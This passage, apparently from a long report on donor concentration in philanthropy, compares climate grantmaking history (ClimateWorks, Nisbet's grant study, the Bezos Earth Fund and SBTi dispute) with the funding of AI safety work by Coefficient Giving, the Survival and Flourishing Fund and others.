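The formula describes changes in giving, which can be much smaller than changes in wealth. An endowed foundation can spread a loss over several years by tying its grants to its average assets. If it gives a fixed percentage of its average assets over the past three years, and those assets halve and don't recover, its grants fall to 83 per cent of the old level in the first year, 67 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. This gives grantees time to look for other donors.

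Good Ventures could delay a cut for longer. Coefficient Giving's grants are expected to total roughly $2 billion in 2026. At that rate, Moskovitz and Tuna's $21 billion would last ten years even without investment returns, or five if the fortune halved. A crash therefore wouldn't force them to cut AI safety grants at once, though Coefficient Giving became more selective after Meta's shares fell in 2022.

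Grants that run for several years offer similar protection. If a donor awards equal three-year grants every year and then stops making new ones, payments fall by a third of their original level in each of the next three years. This protection still depends on the donor being able to pay. The FTX Future Fund could not pay the instalments it had promised once its money was gone.

Gifts of Anthropic shares should carry less risk of having to be repaid. Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, quotes Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, as arguing that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody could reclaim donations that employees had made from shares they earned legitimately. Recipients could still lose future grants.

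Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let people put in money now and recommend grants later. Donors can't take the money back, so the accounts can serve as a reserve for charities in bad years. But the law sets no minimum payout, so money can also sit unspent in good years. As long as an account holds Anthropic shares, its value rises and falls with their price.

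Funding from one committed donor may be steadier than funding from many casual ones. Suppose one field has a single donor, whose giving varies by 15 per cent a year, and another has ten equal donors, whose giving each varies by 60 per cent. The second field's total funding would vary by 19 per cent if its donors were independent, and by 26 per cent if the correlation between them were only 0.1. By this measure the field with one donor is safer, even though it has the highest possible concentration index.

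The same measure can hide the risk that a donor leaves entirely. If every donor has a 5 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, a field with one donor has a 5 per cent chance of losing all its funding that year. A field with ten equal, independent donors loses the same amount on average, but its chance of losing half or more of its funding in a year is about 1 in 16,000. In most years it would have small losses or none, and groups can survive small losses by using reserves or finding other donors.

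Moskovitz and Tuna fit the description of a committed donor fairly well. They have funded AI work for about a decade and want to give away most of their fortune. But they also dropped several areas of work in 2024 while their total giving grew, so a particular group could lose its funding even if they keep supporting the field.

### Evidence from individual non-profits

Researchers have studied for decades whether a non-profit is safer with several sources of income. In *A Methodology for Measuring the Financial Vulnerability of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (1991), Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed four warning signs: low net assets, few sources of revenue, low administrative costs and a low surplus. They measured revenue concentration by summing the squares of each source's share of revenue, as the concentration index does. They counted low administrative costs as a warning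 because they leave less to cut in a crisis. Using the 1983 tax returns of several thousand US charities, they classed a charity as severely at risk if it was in the worst fifth on all four signs. They did not test which charities later failed.

In *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009), Deborah Carroll and Keely Jones Stater used US tax returns from 1991 to 2003 to compare how much charities' revenues fluctuated. Charities that relied more equally on donations, earned income and investments had steadier revenues, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as size. But charities choose their own sources of income, so better management may explain part of the difference.

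*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (Chiako Hung and Mark Hager, 2019) combined 296 estimates from 40 studies and found that the average link between diversification and financial health was positive and statistically significant, but weak. The studies defined financial health in many ways, including growth, reserves and stability, and diversification may help with one while hurting another.

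The best case for concentrated funding is that it may help organisations grow. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), by William Foster and Gail Fine, found that of more than 200,000 US non-profits founded since 1970, 144 had reached $50 million in annual revenue. About 90 per cent of those studied had one dominant type of funding, which supplied just over 90 per cent of their revenue on average. Specialising may have helped them learn what one kind of funder wanted. However, Foster and Fine studied only organisations that had succeeded. Others may have relied just as heavily on one type of funding and closed when it disappeared.

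These results are hard to apply to a whole field because most of the studies count types of revenue, not donors. A charity with 10,000 small donors and no other income counts as fully concentrated, and so does one funded entirely by a single billionaire, though the first could be much safer.

An organisation can also recover from losing a donor in ways that a field can't. A research group that loses Coefficient Giving's support might replace it with a grant from Longview Philanthropy. But if Longview would otherwise have given that money to another AI safety group, the grant doesn't add to the field's total funding, which recovers only if existing donors give more or new ones arrive.

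Groups in the same field can also fail together, which studies of individual organisations would miss. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expected midsize donors to play an outsize role, KSL reports. An AI safety group could apply that lesson by finding ten midsize donors among Anthropic's employees. The group would be less exposed to losing any one of them, but all ten might give less if Anthropic's shares fell.

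## Do more donors produce more strategies?

Ten donors whose fortunes depend on the same share price may still disagree about what to fund. If they do, a research group that one of them turns down can still apply to the other nine. So can a harmful project, so adding donors makes both worthwhile and harmful projects more likely to be funded.

### Missed projects and harmful ones

Suppose a good project needs only one funder, and each funder wrongly rejects it half the time. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that all of them reject it is:

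0.5¹⁰ = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose each funder wrongly accepts a harmful project 5 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the ten pays for it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40, or 40 per cent

If all ten donors follow one adviser, they make one decision between them. The field then misses the good project 50 per cent of the time and funds the harmful one 5 per cent of the time, as it would with a single donor.

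| Independent decisions | Good project missed | Harmful project funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |

The first few funders bring most of the benefit. Going from five funders to ten lowers the chance of missing a good project by 3 percentage points but raises the chance of funding a harmful one by 17. If good and harmful projects are equally common, and a harmful one does as much damage as a good one does good, the fourth funder is the last worth adding. If the good at stake is ten times the harm, the eighth funder is the last worth adding. If the harm is ten times the good, adding even a second funder does more harm than good.

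Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the second kind of error in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, any one of several people can launch a project alone. Each person's estimate of the project's value is its true value plus a random error, and each goes ahead if their estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person misjudges a harmful project as beneficial, the chance that at least one of N people launches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a project whose true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, p is 16 per cent, and the chance that at least one of four people launches it is about half.

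Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The group's average estimate may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic member decides what happens. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting, hold a vote or leave the decision to one person. A field with one main donor already comes close to the last remedy, but nothing then protects it from that person's mistakes. In the example above, those mistakes made the field miss half of the good projects.

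A majority vote has a similar drawback. Five funders who backed only what most of them approved would fund a harmful project about 0.1 per cent of the time, but would still miss half of the good ones. On these numbers, a better rule is to have ten independent funders and back any project that at least two of them approve, which would miss 1 per cent of good projects and fund 9 per cent of harmful ones. Groups that refuse to take more than half of their income from one source effectively apply this rule to themselves.

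People disagree about whether the curse should guide action. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, since dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by defying their peers. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, builds on the concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem is not inherent in collective action.

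For grants, having several funders is probably better on balance. Most bad grants only waste money, which is a much smaller loss than a good project never starting. The exceptions are projects that can set back everyone else's work, such as a campaign that turns a political party against the cause.

These results assume that funders judge projects independently. If ten funders shared one opinion about 30 per cent of projects and judged the rest independently, they would miss 15 per cent of good projects instead of 0.1 per cent, and fund 30 per cent of harmful ones instead of 40 per cent. The shared opinion would remove about 30 per cent of both the benefit and the added harm of having ten funders instead of one.

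### One plan for climate

In the earliest years researchers could measure, US climate grantmaking was no more concentrated than if 13 donors had each given the same amount. But many of the actual donors had been working from the same plan, California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). Six funders, including the Hewlett and Packard foundations, sponsored it. The consultants asked more than 150 experts which measures would prevent the most emissions, and compared the measures by cost, size and urgency.

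The consultants advised donors to concentrate on the United States, the European Union, China and India, with some work in tropical forests. They recommended pushing for a cap on carbon emissions and for reforms in power, industry, buildings, transport and forestry. They thought this would take about $600 million a year in new money, three times what philanthropists were then spending on climate.

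Hewlett responded with the largest grant in its history, a $500 million commitment to help create ClimateWorks, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*. The Energy Foundation, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Pew and MacArthur set up in 1991, already played a similar role in the United States. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* reports that, over the ten years from 2008, the two organisations took in $1.3 billion and $940 million from foundations that wanted experts to choose the grants.

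That comes to about $220 million a year, in a field that The Chronicle estimated at $600 million to $1.2 billion. If little of the money passed through both organisations, their staff influenced about a fifth to slightly more than a third of climate philanthropy, which the list of donors didn't show.

The common plan also meant that donors' efforts failed together. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, traced $368 million that the *Design to Win* funders gave between 2008 and 2011. Most of it supported a few goals, chiefly a price on carbon, renewable energy, a global climate treaty and the closure of coal plants. Just 25 groups received more than half the money. The United Nations summit in Copenhagen ended in 2009 without a binding agreement, and the American bill to cap emissions failed the next year.

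ClimateWorks later commissioned a frank account of its first four years, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Can Philanthropy Curb Climate Change?* (2022) describes. ClimateWorks had spent $50 million on advice to governments before the Copenhagen climate summit and $42 million on consultants. Some staff members called the organisation a "Silicon Valley echo chamber", and one said the consultants' framework was a "straitjacket" that kept ClimateWorks from working with social movements. The McKnight Foundation, one of ClimateWorks' three founders, left after four years, partly because it had no seat on the board.

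Critics disagree about what was wrong with the plan. Nisbet reports that Edouard Morena, a scholar of climate philanthropy, thought it assumed that "the market knows best" and that regulators need only send the right signals. Others thought the Energy Foundation favoured business-friendly reforms over challenges to the power of energy companies. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the funders defined clean energy too narrowly. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt questioned the method itself and recommended "spread betting" across many groups and approaches.

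Researchers disagree about how uniform climate funders were. In 2007, Delfin and Tang found that grants from the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Packard and others went to local activists as well as large national groups. Their evidence predates ClimateWorks, so it can't show whether funding became narrower afterwards.

### What 19 foundations paid for

Nisbet's own study covers the years after these defeats. He collected 2,502 grants, totaling $556.7 million, that 19 foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. He sorted each grant by its main purpose, using grant descriptions and the recipients' websites.

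| Main purpose | Share of money |
|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilising the public | 27.2% |
| Renewable energy and energy efficiency | 25.2% |
| Climate policy and adaptation | 16.4% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 13.0% |
| Limiting fossil fuels | 12.5% |
| Cleaner transport | 3.8% |
| Other low-carbon energy, mostly cleaner natural gas | 1.9% |

The Energy Foundation gave 17 per cent of the money, and the four largest funders together gave 52 per cent. But the concentration index, the sum of the squared shares in Nisbet's list of funders, is only 0.09, equivalent to 11 donors giving equal amounts. Yet none of the 2,502 grants went to promoting nuclear power or making it cheaper. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories, received $1.3 million, or 0.2 per cent. Gunther (2018), in *Philanthropy, groupthink, and climate change*, quotes Nisbet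 as blaming a "very strong, long-standing technology bias towards renewables and efficiency".

Independent choices could explain why none of the 19 foundations made a grant for nuclear power in those five years, but they probably don't. If each foundation had a 15 per cent chance of making at least one such grant, independently of the others, the chance that none would make one would have been only 5 per cent. The foundations seem to have shared an opinion, though they may have reached it from the same evidence about cost and safety rather than by copying one another.

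The common plan is a weaker explanation for the neglect of carbon capture. California Environmental Associates had urged donors to speed up the technology and expected it to supply 1.3 of the 11 gigatons of emission cuts from the recommended measures, or 12 per cent. That figure was for the whole world and Nisbet counted only American grants, but geography alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 12 and 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the funders ignored this part of their own experts' advice.

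The result also depends on which foundations were sampled. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities?*, the Nathan Cummings Foundation had given millions to the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, and the Pritzker Innovation Fund also supported this kind of work. Neither was among the 19. The Cummings foundation also paid for Nisbet's research, so readers have reason to check his interpretation, though anyone can verify the grants. These two exceptions support the case for many donors, because two smaller foundations supported a technology that the leading ones had all passed over.

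Within the sample, too, several strategies depended on one or two foundations that cared about them.

| Strategy | Total, 2011–2015 | Main backers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing coal | $42.2 million | Bloomberg and MacArthur | 83% |
| Divestment from fossil fuels | $1.3 million | Wallace Global Fund | 76% |
| Local adaptation | $17.3 million | Kresge Foundation | 66% |
| Restricting fracking | $6.8 million | Schmidt Family Foundation | 48% |

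Nisbet concludes that smaller funders drove much of the change in strategy after 2010, while the largest ones mostly kept to their old plan. If Kresge had given its climate budget to the Energy Foundation, local adaptation might have received a third as much.

More variety also meant that foundations worked against each other. Some, including Hewlett, paid for campaigns to ban fracking, the method behind the American gas boom. Hewlett and Bloomberg gave the Environmental Defense Fund $5.2 million to make gas production cleaner and safer. The Doris Duke foundation spent $5.2 million protecting wildlife from renewable energy projects, while other foundations were trying to get such projects built faster.

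Nisbet suspects that the fights over fracking and pipelines deepened the partisan divide on climate. If so, a few funders made progress harder for everyone who needed Republican votes, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But nobody has measured that effect, and many activists would say that polite lobbying had already failed.

### How climate funders have responded

After 2012, ClimateWorks stopped choosing grants on that scale and became mainly an adviser that researches strategies and helps foundations coordinate, while the foundations make their own grants. Its income fell from $170 million in 2012 to $54 million in 2015. Larry Kramer, then president of Hewlett, said it had stopped trying to be the "800-pound gorilla in the field", according to *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*.

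The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that climate donors often don't adopt their shared adviser's recommendations, which suggests that they now judge more independently than sharing an adviser would imply. ClimateWorks' chief executive, Helen Mountford, defends coordination in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, saying it lets foundations build on one another's work and avoid duplicating it.

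Opinions can still spread when people change jobs. The Bezos Earth Fund hired ClimateWorks' leader, Charlotte Pera. Its first chief executive, Andrew Steer, came from the World Resources Institute, which had received ClimateWorks grants. Before the fund had a full staff, Bezos planned to give $100 million each to five large environmental groups and $2 million each to a few environmental justice groups. Jacqueline Patterson, who then ran the climate justice programme at the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said she was "livid". After she and others objected, the fund gave $43 million each to the Hive Fund and the Solutions Project, two intermediaries that support grassroots groups.

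Some newer donors have deliberately chosen different strategies. Two Rockefeller heirs started the Equation Campaign in 2021 to help local and Indigenous groups stop new drilling and pipelines. One of them, Rebecca Lambert, compared cutting demand for fossil fuels without cutting supply to using half a pair of scissors. Some of the campaign's grantees had never received a grant before.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, moved in nearly the opposite political direction. Its climate fund supports conservative environmental groups, the "eco-right", to broaden the coalition behind climate policy. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) describes a $3.5 million grant that was the main launch funding for a new group, the Innovation Initiative, after Breakthrough Energy closed its climate programme. The grant is much smaller than the roughly $72 million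 a year Breakthrough had been giving, but it suggests an independent funder can act quickly when a larger one leaves.

Nobody can measure funders' error rates directly, because people disagree about which grants are good and which are harmful. In 2021, for example, ClimateWorks invited climate justice groups to propose projects for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Many of the groups opposed carbon removal because they feared it would prolong the use of fossil fuels and bring new industrial plants to poor neighbourhoods. Basav Sen of the Institute for Policy Studies said that funding it did "a disservice" to the cause. ClimateWorks replied that a United Nations report calls for carbon removal and that the technology won't undercut renewable energy.

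### Where the money went in 2024

By 2024 no sector dominated climate giving. Clean electricity, the largest, received 13 per cent of the money that foundations directed to particular sectors. Giving was more concentrated by region. Menon and Dooley report that the United States and Europe received over 70 per cent of the foundation money meant for a single country or region, and that the gap between them and the rest of the world grew that year.

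Menon blames the gap on practical obstacles. Foundations find it hard to vet groups in unfamiliar countries, know of few candidates there, and face legal costs when they send money abroad. Some boards also restrict where their staff may give. Following the same adviser can't explain the gap, because ClimateWorks has pointed it out in several editions of its funding report, and the 2007 plan put China and India among its four priorities.

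Most large climate foundations are American or European, so they tend to face the same obstacles. Another Californian foundation would add a new opinion about carbon capture, but it might not add one about Kenya. Funding for food and farming across Africa rose from $30 million in 2023 to nearly $80 million in 2024, but that was only 1.3 per cent of what foundations gave to climate mitigation.

### How varied is AI safety funding?

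AI safety offers a clear case of a main funder missing something important. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was "now playing catch-up". Its staff were glad that AISTOF, a much smaller fund, had already been making independent grants in that area.

AISTOF offered a second opinion on what to fund, but had much less money to act on it. It gave about $15 million in 2025, compared with Coefficient Giving's $409 million. The calculation with ten funders assumes that any one of them can pay for a good project in full. When one funder holds most of the money, a smaller one can sustain a few promising groups but can't make up for the larger one's neglect of a whole line of research.

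A dominant funder can, however, correct its mistakes on a large scale, as Coefficient Giving did when it more than doubled its AI safety commitments in 2025. In climate philanthropy, many foundations would have to change their minds to produce a similar shift. The delay still matters if AI is advancing quickly, because research that starts two years late may be less useful.

The other funders have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn gives priority to restricting AI. The measures he lists include certificates for data centres, limits on the speed of development, liability laws, off-switches, and committees with a veto. He also supports positive uses of AI, such as in healthcare. Coefficient Giving groups its grants into three categories: visibility into what AI systems can do, technical and policy safeguards, and training people to work on both. Both funders include controls built into computer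 chips, but slowing AI down is more central to Tallinn's list.

Macroscopic funds research on the welfare of AI systems, which is close to a subject that Good Ventures dropped in 2024. Schmidt Sciences spends part of its wider AI portfolio on making AI more capable. The field therefore covers more strategies than its concentration suggests, but the less common strategies get little money.

New donors will add less variety if they all seek the same advice. Coefficient Giving offers to build a portfolio of grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety. The donors it advises can pay for work that Good Ventures rules out, but if Coefficient Giving's staff overlook a promising line of research, they can't recommend it to anyone. Coefficient Giving has welcomed the independent advice that AISTOF and Longview offer, and it connects donors with both.

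### Several judges for one fortune

A single donor can also get a range of opinions by letting several people decide. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with a method called the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and Tallinn developed it together, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. It works as follows:

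1. The funders agree on a group of recommenders and explain their goals to them.
2. Each recommender reads the applications. For each one, they estimate how valuable the first dollar would be and how much money the group could use before another dollar was worth nothing. They can also change the shape of the curve between those two points.
3. The recommenders read one another's notes, discuss them and revise their estimates.
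4. The funders study the notes and recordings of the discussions. They then draw the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much they value that person's choices.
5. A computer program hands out the money $1,000 at a time. Each funder's next $1,000 goes to the recommender whom that funder values most at that point, who passes it to the application they value most. As money accumulates, the values fall and other choices move to the top.
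6. The funders review the result and make the final decision.

Suppose, for example, that a funder has $80,000 and trusts two recommenders equally. The first rates a laboratory at 10 and a campaign at 0, the second does the reverse, and both rate a training course at 6. Every rating above 0 falls steadily as the grant grows, reaching 0 at $100,000.

Each recommender gets $40,000 to hand out and spends all of it on their favourite, because the favourite's value doesn't drop to 6 until the full $40,000 is spent. The laboratory and the campaign receive $40,000 each, and the course gets nothing. If the funder had averaged the ratings instead, the course would have scored highest and received about $35,000, and the other two would have received about $22,000 each.

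The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this result. According to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours "things that at least one recommender is excited to fund" over things that every recommender likes. It therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as a field with several donors. At the earlier error rates, six independent recommenders would miss only 2 per cent of good projects but would back 26 per cent of harmful ones. If the funder then blocked half of the harmful grants, the share of harmful projects funded would fall to 13 per cent. The discussion in step 3 may expose more mistakes, though it also makes the recommenders' opinions less independent.

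Tallinn has also tried to widen the range of judges. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round had twelve recommenders, and separate tracks for fairness and freedom alongside the main one (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Recommenders may support work outside Tallinn's priorities and sometimes do, according to Granted AI's copy of the fund's published FAQ. But they still work towards goals the funders set, and they are unlikely to include anyone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated.

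The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads decisions more widely through speculation grants. It gives about 40 people, called speculators, a combined budget of roughly $20 million, up from an original $4 million, to make quick grants between rounds. Applicants are guaranteed consideration in the next full round only if they win one of these grants, so they need to convince just one speculator. A speculator's budget can grow through adjustments that the fund calls "impact futures".

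Regranting is simpler. A donor gives several people their own budgets, and each makes grants on their own judgement, without a joint round. Manifund runs such a programme, and a grant can be ready within days. This uses knowledge that a central office may lack, because a researcher often hears of a promising project before its founders apply anywhere. But a regrantor may know only a small circle of people, and unlike in the S-process, nobody compares their choices with the alternatives.

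Coefficient Giving has used another approach, which it calls worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of beliefs about what matters most, such as how much weight to give to animals or future generations. Coefficient Giving sets aside money for several worldviews it finds plausible, instead of funding only the causes that rank highest under the most convincing one. This is partly why one fortune pays for global health, farm animal welfare and AI safety.

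That division creates variety between causes but not within them. AI safety gets a share of the money even in years when global health looks more convincing, but the same AI team still chooses among AI safety projects. Moskovitz's 2026 contributions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons add more variety within the field, because they let people outside Coefficient Giving decide where some of his money goes. The sums are small compared with the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year.

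### The advantages of one large funder

Concentration has benefits that these methods only partly preserve. A large funder can spread the cost of expertise over more grants. If it takes $5 million a year to employ specialists who understand a field, a funder giving $500 million a year spends 1 per cent of its budget on them. Ten funders giving $50 million each would have to spend 10 per cent, and they would compete for the same few specialists. Many would probably settle for less expertise, which would raise their error rates.

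Grantees also save time. The Energy Foundation's grantees could "shop at one source", a phrase Nisbet takes from Morena, instead of pitching to each of its backers. If ten funders each want a separate application that takes two weeks to write, one staff member spends 20 weeks a year on applications. In a small research group, that person may also be the lead researcher.

A large funder can change a field's direction quickly, as Coefficient Giving did in 2025, but it doesn't necessarily decide on individual grants quickly. Coefficient Giving allows up to three months to decide on training and other fieldbuilding projects. Smaller AI safety funders such as AISTOF specialise in making grants quickly.

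ClimateWorks' first years also show that money and expertise don't guarantee good judgement. Its donors paid for the opinions of 150 experts and tens of millions of dollars of consulting, but the resulting plan was still based on the mistaken assumption that governments wanted to act. More analysis of the same kind would hardly have helped, because the planners shared that assumption.

Funders can get some of the savings and still decide separately which groups to fund. They can accept a common application form, pay jointly for research and tell each other what they have learned about a group. ClimateWorks has worked roughly this way since its restructuring. Sharing evidence also helps prevent harmful grants, since a funder who hears why nine others said no may reconsider. But the more funders rely on the same research, the more likely they are to repeat its mistakes.

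## How does dependence on one donor affect the groups it funds?

A group that gets most of its income from one donor has a reason to avoid annoying that donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this changes the group's work. They usually see only that the group and its donor agree, and the donor may have chosen the group because they already agreed.

### Four ways a donor can affect a group

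Self-censorship happens when staff keep quiet for fear of losing a grant. It's hard to detect because it consists of what people don't say, but journalists sometimes find traces of it. In The Guardian's *Why climate experts are wary of the Bezos Earth Fund* (2024), researchers, policy advisers and charity staff criticised the fund's influence. Some asked the paper not to name them because they feared for their own funding, and others may have refused to talk at all.

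A group can also drift towards a donor's priorities by proposing the projects it thinks the donor will like. A whole field can drift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five groups support a policy and five oppose it, each with $1 million a year. If a donor gives the supporters another $5 million, the supporters' share of the money rises from half to two-thirds. In climate policy, Sam Van den plas of the campaign group Carbon Market Watch warned that the Earth Fund, which had given at least $45 million to carbon market initiatives, might drown out critics of those markets. The fund disputes that its grants are unbalanced.

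A donor can also damage a group's credibility. Lawmakers who distrust the donor may ignore sound research that the donor paid for. A separate problem, conflict of interest, arises when the donor would gain or lose money depending on what the group concludes.

Distrust and conflicts of interest can exist even if the donor has no influence. To show influence, critics would need evidence that a group acted differently because of its donor, such as an instruction or threat from the donor, or a decision that changed after one. In the best-known dispute of this kind in climate philanthropy, some of this evidence exists, but not all of it.

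### The Bezos Earth Fund and the Science Based Targets initiative

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) writes standards for companies' climate targets and checks whether the targets meet them. Five organisations, including the World Resources Institute and the conservation group WWF, founded it in 2015. By the end of 2024, SBTi had approved targets for more than 6,900 companies, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024).

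In 2021 the Bezos Earth Fund promised SBTi $18 million over three years, an average of $6 million a year. The Guardian's *Jeff Bezos’ Earth Fund Cuts Off a Key Nonprofit* reports that the Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation were SBTi's two core funders and together supplied 61 per cent of its funding in 2024. If the two gave equal amounts, the Earth Fund's share would be about 30 per cent.

The true share for 2024 may have been lower. The Earth Fund made its last payment in November 2023, according to ESG Post's *Bezos Earth Fund ends funding for Science Based Targets Initiative*. SBTi became active as a separate charity the next month, and its accounts don't list the Earth Fund among its funders. The accounts include a one-off $10.2 million grant from an unnamed partner that had housed some of SBTi's work, but they don't give the money's original source.

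The dispute was about carbon offsets, credits that let a company count emission cuts made elsewhere against its own emissions. SBTi didn't let companies use offsets to meet their targets for "scope 3" emissions, which come from their suppliers and from customers using their products. These emissions are hard to cut. A carmaker, for example, may buy parts from hundreds of firms.

In March 2024 the Earth Fund and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF) hosted meetings in London on how companies should account for emissions. According to Bloomberg's *Inside the Controversy That's Divided the Carbon Offsets Market*, the hosts didn't at first invite non-profits that favoured strict rules, but added them later. In one session, speaker after speaker told the two SBTi representatives that their rule was holding back the offset market. Witnesses said one attendee grabbed a representative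 by the shoulder while making this argument. Attendees told the Financial Times that the Earth Fund itself argued for offsets at the meeting.

Less than a month later, on 9 April, SBTi's board announced that it had "decided to extend" the use of environmental certificates, including carbon credits, to scope 3 emissions. Staff said the board had not consulted them or SBTi's independent technical council, and had pre-empted an unfinished review of the evidence. They wrote a letter calling for the resignation of the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and of the board members who had supported the announcement. Of the fourteen staff members who replied to the Financial Times, twelve said that they and most of their colleagues were unhappy with the board, and two gave no opinion.

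On 12 April SBTi (2024) added a clarification that no standard had changed, and that any change would need research, a public consultation and the technical council's approval. A week later SBTi (2024) called the announcement a "strategic steer" within the board's powers, and said the board regretted that it was "open to misinterpretation". Amaral left at the end of July. He had expressed "deep regret" at the fallout but stood by the decision, according to *Head of group overseeing corporate climate targets quits after backlash*.

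### Did the fund influence the board?

Critics pointed first to the timing. Juliette de Grandpré, a technical adviser to SBTi who worked at the NewClimate Institute, told The Guardian it was "hard not to see a link" between the London meeting and the board's decision. According to the campaign group GRAIN, the fund's chief executive, Andrew Steer, had repeatedly argued that companies should be allowed to offset half of their scope 3 emissions.

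Two board members also had ties to the fund. Iván Duque, a former president of Colombia, held a Bezos fellowship, and Ani Dasgupta led the World Resources Institute, to which the fund had awarded $100 million. There was also a possible commercial motive. In 2023 SBTi had removed Amazon from its list of participating companies for failing to submit revised targets. Amazon said that changes in SBTi's method had made it difficult to submit accurate targets. Amazon had once been a core funder of SBTi, according to SBTi's *How we are funded*.

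The Earth Fund replied that it made no decisions for SBTi, had no seat on its board and played no part in the announcement. It added that some board members had supported carbon markets long before the announcement. Steer said that any suggestion that the standard-setters it funded didn't make their own decisions was "clearly wide of the mark".

The Earth Fund's role in the lobbying is well supported. It co-hosted a meeting where people pressed its own grantee to relax a rule, and attendees say the fund joined in. Nobody has shown that this changed the board's decision. The board members may simply have agreed with the fund, and they were hearing the same argument from others. Amaral had already faced fierce criticism over offsets at a dinner hosted by several climate funders during the 2023 United Nations summit in Dubai. The Earth Fund had made its last payment five months before the announcement,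 so it could have refused a new grant but had no instalment left to withhold.

If the fund did sway the board, the effect didn't last. SBTi's revised standard, published in June 2026, still bars companies from using offsets to meet their targets. Hans and Mooldijk (2026) confirm this in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*. They work for the NewClimate Institute, which had condemned the board's 2024 announcement, so they had little reason to overlook a concession.

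Supporters of carbon markets did gain from the new standard. It recognises companies that buy credits in addition to cutting their own emissions, according to Carbon Pulse's *SBTi unveils new Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026). From 2035 companies must also support carbon removal equal to at least 1 per cent of their emissions. But SBTi adopted these rules after two years of work and consultation, and after the Earth Fund's grant had ended.

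### How the funding ended

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Earth Fund had ended its support for SBTi. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the decision, according to Silicon UK's *Jeff Bezos's $10bn Earth Fund Halts Climate Group Backing*. The Financial Times said the decision followed complaints by SBTi staff about the fund's influence. Its sources also thought Bezos wanted better relations with Donald Trump. Doreen Stabinsky, a member of SBTi's technical council, told The Guardian that Bezos was "bowing down to Trump".

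The fund and SBTi both said that a three-year grant had ended on schedule. The fund said it had made no decision about further money because SBTi hadn't asked for any. This doesn't rule out the other explanations, since SBTi may not have applied because it expected a refusal or because the fund's support had become an embarrassment. UNN's *Bezos scales back $10 billion climate fund* reports that the fund kept supporting the World Resources Institute, which suggests that it hadn't abandoned this kind of work altogether.

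The Earth Fund's departure left SBTi more dependent on the IKEA Foundation, the only core funder named in its accounts. If the foundation gave all the core funding except the one-off grant, it supplied about 58 per cent of SBTi's remaining income up to the end of 2024.

Most of the rest, 38 per cent, came from fees paid by companies that wanted SBTi to approve their targets. SBTi's subsidiary had been charging those fees for only six months, so a full year would probably bring in more. SBTi says that money from companies doesn't influence its decisions about their targets. But an organisation that relies on fees earns more when more companies apply, and strict rules may put them off. Hans and Mooldijk, who don't blame the fees, worry that the new standard is already so flexible that SBTi will recruit many companies without distinguishing the ambitious ones.

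### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz and Tuna have a financial stake in Anthropic, a company that their grantees study. On Coefficient Giving's advice, their foundation has funded groups that measure AI models' abilities or advise governments on controlling them, including Epoch AI, RAND and the Center for New American Security.

Tuna told Forbes India that they moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

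After the transfer, the couple should no longer profit personally if Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy still would. If the stake was worth about $3 billion at Anthropic's listing price and new regulation then cut the company's value by 10 per cent, the vehicle holding the stake would lose $300 million. That is a little over 1 per cent of the couple's combined personal and foundation wealth. Avoiding such a loss seems a weak reason not to support regulation, especially for people who plan to give away most of their fortune. Selling the shares would remove that reason.

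Personal ties are harder to remove. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Many Anthropic employees also share social circles with the people who run AI safety groups.

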